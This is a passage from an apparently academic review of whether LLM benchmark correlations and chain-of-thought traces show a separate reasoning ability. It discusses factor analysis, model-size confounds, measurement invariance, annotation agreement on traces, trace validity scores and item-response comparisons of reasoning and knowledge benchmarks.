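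Later studies with more recent benchmarks also found a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second. The loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, with 0.87 for the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.83 for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects. These loadings imply a correlation of about 0.72 between the two benchmarks, although AIME mostly requires working through problems and MMLU-Pro covers subjects such as law and history.

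A single factor can explain most of the variance and still leave some correlations unexplained. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed two versions of a leaderboard, each with six benchmarks, covering 3,792 and 1,543 models. In both versions all the benchmarks loaded on one factor, but that factor alone did not reproduce the correlations well, so Federiakin allowed some pairs of benchmarks to be correlated for other reasons too. This improved the fit, but for the older version it was still poor by one of the usual measures.

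One of these pairs was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles, and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries about 1,000 words long. Their leftover correlation was 0.23, which Federiakin attributes to multi-step reasoning. This may reflect a separate ability, but Federiakin chose the pairs after looking at the data, and this correlation appeared only when the scores included a correction for guessing. A leftover correlation between MuSR and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, appeared with and without the correction. Federiakin attributes it to multi-step reasoning in one case and to the need to handle a lot of context in the other. Because either explanation could account for the correlation, it is weak evidence for reasoning on its own.

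The number of factors also depends on how researchers do the analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, including one for graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning. It uses varimax rotation, which replaces the original factors with uncorrelated ones that reproduce the correlations between tests equally well, chosen so that each test loads mainly on a few factors. This can make the factors easier to name, but it tends to divide a general factor among them. Finding eight factors this way therefore does not rule out a general ability.

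A general factor can hide differences that matter to somebody choosing a model. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 models to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They conclude that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. Somebody who picks the top 50 models by total score for reasoning-heavy work will miss about 22% of the models that are best at science and mathematics. However, most of the 50 would also be picked by their science and mathematics scores. The split between subjects is also only a rough guide to the split between reasoning and recall, because many science questions test recall of facts.

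A strong general factor could reflect either deliberation or recall, since deliberating better and having seen more exam questions could each raise a model's scores in every subject. But it is evidence against the assumption that a high score on a "reasoning benchmark" measures something a knowledge test would miss.

### Whether reasoning models changed the pattern

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, proposes that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test. It computes the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Unlike the latent factor model, this method does not separate out error specific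 to each test.

The first component captured 90% of the variance, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the component's share fell to 77%. The share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024. In a separate analysis with four benchmarks, it was only 64% among models released after September 2024, a period when OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models appeared.

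This looks like a general ability splitting into several, and Krakauer suggests that one of them may be a capacity for deep search, at which reasoning models excel. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. In the larger groups, the second component was never stronger than chance would produce, and Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second dimension is only suggestive. The fall from 92% to 77% is also uncertain, because each period included only seven models. With seven models, data with no real correlations would give a first component of at least 58% about one time in twenty. The fall also came before o1, so training models to write traces cannot explain it.

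When Krakauer also subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so after the subtraction a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and if one is above zero, others have to be below it. For five scores with similar variances, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

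The general factor may also be weaker because models score near the maximum on some benchmarks. When nearly all models score above 90%, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, and noisy scores correlate less with scores on other benchmarks.

### The effect of model size

Scores can also rise together because some models are larger than others. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with size, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if they have nothing else in common. A latent factor would produce the same correlation, so researchers who have no data on size may mistake it for an ability.

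Researchers can calculate how much correlation remains between two benchmarks after removing their relation to size:

$$r_{12\cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and $r_{1s}$ and $r_{2s}$ are their correlations with size. In the example, the result is 0. If the benchmarks had correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.64, the result would be 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44.

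Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, so a linear relation with parameter count would explain about 29% of the variance in general ability. Much of the rest could still reflect scale in a broader sense, because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on.

#### Separating size from ability

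Kearns tries to separate size from ability with what he calls the structured capabilities model. In this model, size affects a set of latent abilities, and the abilities affect the scores:

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ is how strongly each ability grows with model size, and $u$ is the part of each ability that size does not explain. The scores $x'$ are on a stretched scale because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. On a task with two options, where guessing gives 50%, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as one from 75% to 80%.

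Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis, without model size or the stretched scale, gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The full statistical model gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac found was probably one too.

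Another of Kearns's results undermines this conclusion. When he used the stretched scale but left size out, the three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as in the full model, so the change of scale alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. In a simpler check, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64 and fell only to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. All three factors also increase with size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a general ability could still explain that correlation.

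Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16 for his model and 1.47 for a method that uses principal components, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But predictions from the number of parameters alone had an error of 3.56, which suggests that the scores reflect something besides size.

None of the three main factors is clearly a reasoning factor. The first has its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects and reading simple formulas. Logical deduction loads on the second, but less strongly than spotting sarcasm does. The third appears mostly in the largest models and has high loadings on tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them. It comes closest to what deliberation would produce, because each swap has to be applied to the result of the previous one. However, the leaderboard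 scored models by which answer option they gave the highest probability, so the models wrote no traces. The third factor may reflect multi-step computation inside the network, but it cannot be evidence that the models deliberate in their traces.

It is also debatable whether a factor that follows model size is an illusion. Among pupils aged 6 to 16, reading and arithmetic scores correlate partly because both improve with age. Controlling for age shows whether pupils who read well for their age are also good at arithmetic for their age, but the older pupils really are better at both. Larger models may likewise be better at reasoning because they are larger. The confound means only that correlated scores do not establish a common ability.

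### From differences between models to a process inside one

Factor analysis usually treats each case as independent. This is reasonable for people picked at random, but many entries on a public leaderboard are slightly retrained copies or mixtures of the same few models. Suppose 500 of 4,000 entries descend from a model trained on a lot of mathematics. All 500 inherit its strength, which makes the mathematics tests correlate more strongly across the whole sample. Researchers could then find a mathematics factor that comes mostly from one company's choice of training data. They would also overestimate how certain their results are, because 500 related models provide much less information than 500 unrelated ones.

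Ilić and Gignac checked for this problem by repeating their analysis with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and the results were similar. This is reassuring, but they made the smallest sample by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. That sample could still include models that have very different names but come from the same original. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so his sample may contain many more related models.

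Even with a perfect sample, a factor describes how models differ from one another, while deliberation happens within a single model as it works on a problem. For example, a company with a large budget might buy good training data for both mathematics and law. Its models' scores in the two subjects would rise together even if the models answered mathematics and law questions in completely different ways.

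A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Krakauer mentions an old account of human intelligence by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which the factor arises because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills. If there are 100 unrelated skills that each vary equally between models, and each test draws on a random 50, then any two tests share about 25 skills and their scores correlate at about 0.5. For a language model, the skills could be thousands of remembered facts and solution patterns.

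A dominant component can also appear in tests that do not measure ability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models filled in 45 psychological questionnaires made for people, a single component captured 47.1% of the variance between models. Such questionnaires mostly ask people to describe themselves, so reasoning ability is not an obvious explanation for the pattern.

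The lack of a reasoning factor does not show that models do not deliberate. Runners need a heart to finish a marathon, but having one does not explain why some are faster than others, because they all have one. Similarly, if every model in a sample deliberated equally well, deliberation would not show up as a factor. The prediction that reasoning scores form a separate group therefore also assumes that models differ in how well they deliberate and that these differences affect some tests much more than others.

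### Whether a test measures the same thing in models and people

When researchers give a factor a name such as "fluid reasoning", they borrow a meaning from research on people. This is justified only if the tests work the same way for models as for people. For example, we can infer that someone has an unusually good working memory if they multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, but we can't infer this about a pocket calculator that does the same multiplication.

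Psychologists call the necessary condition measurement invariance. For a test with one latent ability, the score on item $i$ is:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The ability is $\xi$, the loading is $\lambda_i$, and the error is $\varepsilon_i$. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected score when the ability is zero on the chosen scale. Under metric invariance, the loadings are the same in both groups, so a given difference in ability has the same effect on scores. Comparing the groups' average ability requires a stronger form of invariance, with equal intercepts as well. Otherwise, one group might score higher only because the format suits it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without testing for invariance, researchers cannot treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's.

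Most of the evidence that invariance fails comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree both with statements that indicated a trait and with statements that indicated its opposite. Their answers also did not form the five groups that people's answers form. A common measure of consistency could still be high, so high consistency alone does not show that a test still measures what it was made to measure. *GYROval* (2026) describes a larger comparison in which response biases accounted for 81–90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9–16% for people.

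These figures do not apply directly to reasoning tests, because a habit of agreeing with everything distorts a personality score but does not help a model solve an equation. Ability tests can fail in other ways, though, as work by Haznitrama and colleagues illustrates. They adapted Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning in which people work out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fill in the missing cell. One version used pictures, and the other used strings of characters that followed rules such as having an even number of vowels.

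The researchers argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning, by definition, does not depend on whether a problem consists of words or pictures. But a definition of the ability cannot establish that a particular test measures it. Nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice text version, while people in an earlier study averaged 81% on the pictures. GPT-5 scored 54% on the text and about 28% on the pictures. If both versions measured the same ability in the same way in people and models, the version that is harder for people should usually be harder for models too. The human sample was small and the two versions used different problems, but a reversal this large makes it hard to say what a score of 54% means about a model's fluid reasoning.

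Haznitrama and colleagues used two further tests, one of working memory and one of adapting to changed rules, to compare which conditions were harder for people and which were harder for models. Only two of the ten models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another, and agreement for the other eight was close to zero or negative. The memory test also had to be changed for the models, which received a full record of their earlier moves. People given the same record made few mistakes, because remembering had been the hard part for them. Several models still did badly in the picture version, so the same score on this test can reflect forgetting in a person and a failure to use available information in a model.

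Some researchers think that requiring strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* points out that researchers use a well-known index of human values to compare countries, even though the index does not meet this requirement across them. Not every claim about deliberation requires a comparison with people, either. Researchers can study whether a model's steps determine its answer by looking at the model alone. But to claim that a model reasons at a human level, they need tests that work similarly for models and people.

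Invariance can also fail between language models. Nwadike and colleagues point out that one model may have to search for an answer that another reaches by completing a familiar pattern. An ordinary factor analysis gives each test the same loadings for every model, so it treats both models' scores as measures of the same ability.

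## Structural evidence from traces: do they have the parts of deliberation?

A trace might show how a model works through a single problem, which benchmark scores cannot. If models deliberate, their traces should show them breaking problems down, checking results, backing out of dead ends and revising earlier steps. These behaviors should appear where the problem calls for them, and traces that contain them should end in correct answers more often. Researchers have found all of these behaviors in traces, but the evidence is much more mixed on whether they appear in the right places and whether they help.

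### How researchers label a trace

A trace can run to thousands of words without a heading, so researchers have to split it into pieces before labeling them. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, split traces from programming tasks at blank lines, then split any piece longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Two annotators gave each piece one of six labels, such as "verification" or "revision and repair", without knowing whether the model's program worked.

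The annotators agreed on 68.6% of 3,943 pieces. Some of that is luck, because two people who label at random will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.57, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 27% of the pieces. In an earlier trial with 92 pieces and three annotators, a similar statistic was 0.79, so the labels were less reliable in the main study than the trial suggested.

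Other studies leave most of the labelling to language models. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) had two models divide 3,376 traces into spans and give each span one of eight labels. On a sample, these labels matched those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.816. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o read 15,282 whole traces and mark nine behaviours as present or absent. When other models labelled 600 of the traces, kappa for self-correction was between 0.53 and 0.82.

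High agreement shows only that the labellers apply the same rule. If they all label any occurrence of "wait, let me check" as "verification", they will agree whether or not the model checked anything.

### The parts and their order

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in R1's traces. They illustrate these with 400 examples, which GPT-4o labelled and they inspected. R1 first restates the problem. In the second stage, the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. This stage is usually the longest. R1 then reconsiders its work in "reconstruction cycles" before making a final decision. The restatement was about the same length in every kind of task, and the total length varied mainly with the amount of reconsideration.

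In one trace, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three friends, including Pierre, sit together. It treats the friends as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes Pierre's seat, puts the other two on either side of him and gets 240, because it has left out the seatings with Pierre at the end of the trio. The trace then includes a remark that the results conflict and a question about which is right. R1 continues for at least 20 cycles, trying new approaches in some and returning to old ones in others, and at one point gets 480.

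Continuing was at least reasonable there, because two methods had given different results. Another trace works through a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 reaches the total of three bolts, then returns three times to whether "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fibre. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, and they doubt that such repeated checks show that the model monitors its progress as a person would.

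In programming, which parts appear in a trace and in what order depend on the task. Yin and colleagues found that a version of R1 went from understanding to design, planning and verification in 91.4% of its traces for writing new programs, compared with 17.0% for other tasks. A simple classifier given only features of the labelled actions identified which of four tasks the model was doing about 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang and colleagues found that 46.1% of the pieces in bug-fixing traces were about locating the fault, compared with none in traces for writing new code.

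So the structure of a trace suits the kind of task. But a model that had only learned what a debugging write-up looks like would produce a similar structure. The four reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested fixed fewer than 8% of the bugs on average, even though their traces were mostly about finding faults and planning repairs. The low fix rate may have other causes, since the models usually saw only part of each project's code.

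Marjanović and colleagues also warn that R1's human-like patterns may come partly from its training examples. Nyandwi and colleagues found some support for this in two versions of the open model OLMo-3 that had learned from examples but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The version trained for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, and the ordinary version in 1.0%. Imitation therefore seems enough to produce self-correction. It is a less convincing explanation for R1-Zero, which learned to write self-correcting phrases without a stage of training on example traces.

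### Whether models check where they need to

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every place in a trace where a possible answer appeared, and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

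A check that confirms an answer can still be a real check. An accountant who adds up a column twice usually gets the same total. The share of wrong answers that the checks correct matters more than how often they confirm the first answer. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of three points means it corrected a net one in ten of its wrong answers. Comparing first and final answers also misses any mistake the model corrects before it reaches a first answer, and there may be many of these on hard problems.

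A more serious problem for the deliberation hypothesis is that the models reflected more on the easier problem sets than on the harder ones. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's rumination increased with difficulty, but they measured it partly by counting the five-word sequences that recur in a trace, and longer texts tend to repeat more phrases anyway.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on traces cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was about four points higher after training on traces with six answers than on traces with one. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Examples full of checking can thus make a model more accurate without teaching it to correct itself.

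### Which behaviours go with right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, mostly from the same families and with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each behaviour $b$ goes with correct answers by its lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

The table gives the share of traces that show each behaviour on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the lift across all three text benchmarks in the study.

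| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Considering alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Using the right facts or framework | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |

The behaviours that make a trace sound thoughtful are much more common in reasoning models, but they have the weakest links to correct answers. Reasoning models write longer traces, which gives these behaviours more chances to appear. For text models, however, the difference remained among traces of similar length, except the shortest.

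The two very high lifts are less trustworthy because GPT-4o saw the correct answers while labelling. It judged the confidence to be fitting in 84.7% of traces with right answers and 0.6% of those with wrong ones. A trace that ends in a wrong answer but admits serious doubt should also count as fitting, so 0.6% is suspiciously low. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was also rare, at 3.4%, among lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was bad. However, GPT-4o also labelled the lucky guesses, so a poor overall impression of a trace could have produced both labels. Measurement theorists call this method variance, which is agreement between scores that comes from how they were measured.

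*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that knowing the answer affects such judgements. The researchers gave seven models the same written solutions to physics problems with either a true or a false answer, which the prompt described as certified. When a solution reached a wrong conclusion, the models reported errors 66 percentage points less often if the certified answer matched that conclusion than if it was the true answer. When a solution had no errors, they reported errors 58 points more often if the certified answer was false than if it was true, and 83% of the new complaints were about a step in the middle of the solution.

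The low lifts may also be misleading, because hard questions lead to more doubt and correction as well as more wrong answers. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues had a small model answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times and compared traces for the same question. Self-correction then had a lift of 27 points in the reasoning version of the model and 8 in the ordinary version. Expressing doubt had a lift close to zero in the reasoning version. The title of their paper therefore fits the results for doubt well, but fits those for self-correction less well.

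Yin and colleagues compared traces that a panel of models, with human help on close calls, had judged valid or invalid. In one model's traces for writing programs, 46.6% of the valid ones went from verification to planning and back to verification, compared with 19.6% of the invalid ones. A loop between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution appeared in 15.9% of valid traces and 56.4% of invalid ones. But a trace counted as valid if it was consistent and made coherent progress towards a solution, whether or not the program worked, so it is unsurprising that traces judged to lack progress contained this loop more often.

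*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tests whether the behaviours in a trace are linked to correct answers. It classifies them using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental tasks from remembering to creating. A statistical model using the mix and order of these levels in 9,132 traces, along with trace length, ranked a random correct trace above a random incorrect one 67.6% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a baseline and 50% for guessing. The pattern of behaviours therefore provides some information about correctness, but not much.

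### One trace coded two ways

Suppose a teacher buys 17 packs of six pens and hands out 40 pens, and a model has to work out how many are left. Two researchers might code its trace like this:

| Step | Trace | Coded for behaviours | Coded for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 6 = 96 pens | Breaks the problem down | False |
| 2 | 96 − 40 = 56 pens left | Reaches an answer | Correct subtraction, false result |
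| 3 | Wait. 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 17 × 6 = 102 | Checks and corrects | True |
| 4 | 102 − 40 = 62 pens left | Revises the answer | True |

The first researcher sees what deliberation should look like, because the model goes back when something has gone wrong and uses the corrected number in the next step. The second sees a model that got a simple multiplication wrong and carried the mistake into an answer. A model that had written 102 straight away would not have needed to correct itself.

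Self-correction is a sign both of an earlier mistake and of recovery from it. In the text traces that Nyandwi and colleagues studied, it appeared in 46.2% of lucky guesses but 24.0% of traces with sound reasoning. Yet among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. A single figure for all traces mixes these two effects. It would be more informative to count how often a model corrects itself when there is a mistake and how often it claims to find one when there is none.

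### Whether the steps are correct

Labelling step 3 as a check does not show that its arithmetic, 17 × 6 = 102, is correct. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to test the validity of traces separately. They call a trace valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Where possible, they want a program to do the checking, for example by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof-checker or repeating the model's calls to outside tools. They rank evidence for reasoning in levels: level 0 consists of answers alone, level 1 adds untested traces, and level 2 adds checks of the steps. Counts of behaviours without such checks are level 1 evidence.

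They propose two scores. For a trace with $T$ steps, where $v_t$ is 1 if step $t$ passes and 0 if it fails, these are:

$$\text{step validity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t, \qquad \text{verified solution} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

Researchers then average each score over all traces. In the example with the pens, a program that checks only arithmetic would fail step 1 and pass the rest, so step validity is 0.75 and the verified-solution score is 0. Padding can raise step validity, which would reach 0.9 if the model repeated correct sums in six more steps. The verified-solution score would stay at 0 even though the model found and fixed its mistake, as a deliberating model should. A fairer version might check only the steps that the final answer depends on, here steps 3 and 4.

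Arguments in many subjects can't be checked mechanically, and experts often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. In the main study, eight language models that did not see the correct answer found the first wrong step in an average of 26% of the faulty solutions.

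That study also indicates how often a correct answer hides a false step. Three leading models of early 2026 wrote 237 solutions, of which 154 had the right answer. Of these 154, 24 contained an error. In 22 of the 24, the model repaired the error, or the error concerned a side issue or was too small to affect the answer. Only the other two lacked a sound argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether adding a mute to a violin raises or lowers one of its resonance frequencies. It correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that a different quantity, an amplitude, decreases. The models wrote these solutions as numbered steps on request, so the results may not carry over to their raw traces.

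If every step is correct, the trace contains a real argument for the answer, which rules out a lucky guess preceded by nonsense. But the model could have memorised the whole argument, or written it without using it. For example, it might settle on 62 before writing anything, then produce correct steps because worked solutions usually contain them. To find out whether the model used a step, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes too, as Nwadike and colleagues point out. A trace can also fail the check even though the model used its steps. If the model had stopped after step 2, for instance, the mistake in step 1 might well have led it to answer 56.

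## Do reasoning benchmarks agree with each other and differ from the rest?

Most researchers who applied factor analysis to benchmark scores found little sign of a separate reasoning ability. Another approach is to compare directly how individual benchmarks rank models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. They also examined whether tests correlate because they have the same format, which ordinary factor analysis leaves out.

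### Crossing abilities with formats

Students who are good at eliminating wrong options tend to do better on multiple-choice tests of both history and physics. Scores on the two tests will therefore correlate across students even if knowledge of one subject is unrelated to knowledge of the other. Every test combines a trait, such as knowledge of physics, with a method, such as multiple choice. To separate their effects, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The table of the resulting correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

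Here is a small one for language models, with invented numbers. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's results agree when it is repeated.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Knowledge, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
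| Reasoning, free response | **0.70** | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.45 | (0.85) |

The figures in bold are correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats. Convergent evidence requires these to be high. Discriminant evidence requires them to be higher than both the 0.30 correlations, between tests that share neither an ability nor a format, and the 0.45 correlations, between tests that share only a format. If the matrix covers three or more abilities, Campbell and Fiske also want the same pattern of correlations between abilities in every format.

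The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 indicates method variance, since reasoning and knowledge correlate more strongly when both tests have the same format. This amount does little harm. But if 0.70 and 0.45 were swapped, the tests would mainly measure skill at multiple choice and skill at free response. If every correlation were about 0.70, the reasoning tests would agree with one another, but we would have no reason to say they measured reasoning rather than knowledge.

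Campbell and Fiske found both problems in tests for people. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Presumably, children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything. In another study, three parts of a test of social intelligence, including memory for faces and sense of humour, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary mental test that used different kinds of task. These correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

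### Correcting for unreliable measures

Chance errors make correlations lower than they would otherwise be. On a benchmark with 30 questions, a model can gain or lose several places by luck, and its luck on one benchmark has nothing to do with its luck on another. Psychologists use this formula to estimate what the correlation would be without such errors:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

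Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √0.56, or about 0.80, so the two abilities overlap much more than the observed correlation suggests.

Unreliability can also hide a real difference. Suppose that without measurement error, two reasoning benchmarks would correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.75 with a knowledge benchmark. If the reasoning benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.70 and the knowledge benchmark has a reliability of 0.95, the observed correlations will be 0.63 and 0.61, so the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02.

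The correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how psychological scales correlate in people and in language models. It corrects only the human correlations, on the grounds that models have no equivalent of the measurement error in one person's answers. With shorter scales, its result depended on how many of the least reliable ones it excluded. For benchmarks, researchers can at least split the questions into two random halves and check whether both halves rank the models alike.

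### The order of 53 models

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on their 56 benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks were meant to test capabilities, which they sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 were meant to test safety-related properties such as bias. The labels came from what each benchmark's makers said it measured, or from the categories in HELM, an earlier large comparison of models.

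These benchmarks don't cover every combination of ability and format, so the researchers could not fill in a complete matrix. Instead, they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The researchers then compared the average correlation for pairs of benchmarks with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels.

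Before doing so, they removed eight benchmarks with uninformative rankings. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, scores depended heavily on whether models kept to the answer format. For example, the instructions for bAbI were to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

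Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, with an average correlation 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. But capability benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well. Excluding summarisation, which did differ from the rest, the difference in average correlation between same-label and different-label pairs was zero to two decimal places. It was −0.01 among models released before October 2024 and zero among newer ones, so the result does not depend on old, weak models.

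This matches the case in the invented matrix where all the correlations are about equally high. The high correlations are convergent evidence that the benchmarks measure some ability, but there is no discriminant evidence that this ability is reasoning.

Benchmarks in a group can agree closely even when they have little in common. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each of five reasoning benchmarks had an average tau of 0.71 to 0.79 with the other four. A test of emotional intelligence had a similar average, 0.75, with the rest of its group, two tests of following instructions and two of academic knowledge. The agreement among the reasoning benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence for a reasoning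 ability than it looks. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the larger ones may simply have done better on everything.

### One shared ability or two

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks where each answer counts as right or wrong. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is:

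$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

The model's ability is $\theta_m$ and the question's difficulty is $b_i$. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is about 73%.

For every pair of benchmarks, the researchers compared two versions of this formula. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They fitted both to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the other 20%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a version gives a random correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a random incorrect one. If two benchmarks draw on different abilities, the version with separate abilities should have a clearly higher AUC.

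| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two for reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two for over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Two for refusal | 0.021 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped less when one was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge than when both were labelled reasoning. Desai and colleagues conclude that the two labels do not mark distinguishable concepts. The figures also suggest that the problem is mainly with the reasoning label, because knowledge benchmarks are nearly interchangeable, while reasoning benchmarks differ more from one another than from knowledge benchmarks. The reasoning label covers tasks as different as competition mathematics, law-school admission questions, choosing plausible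 continuations in HellaSwag, and judging whether two database entries describe the same thing.

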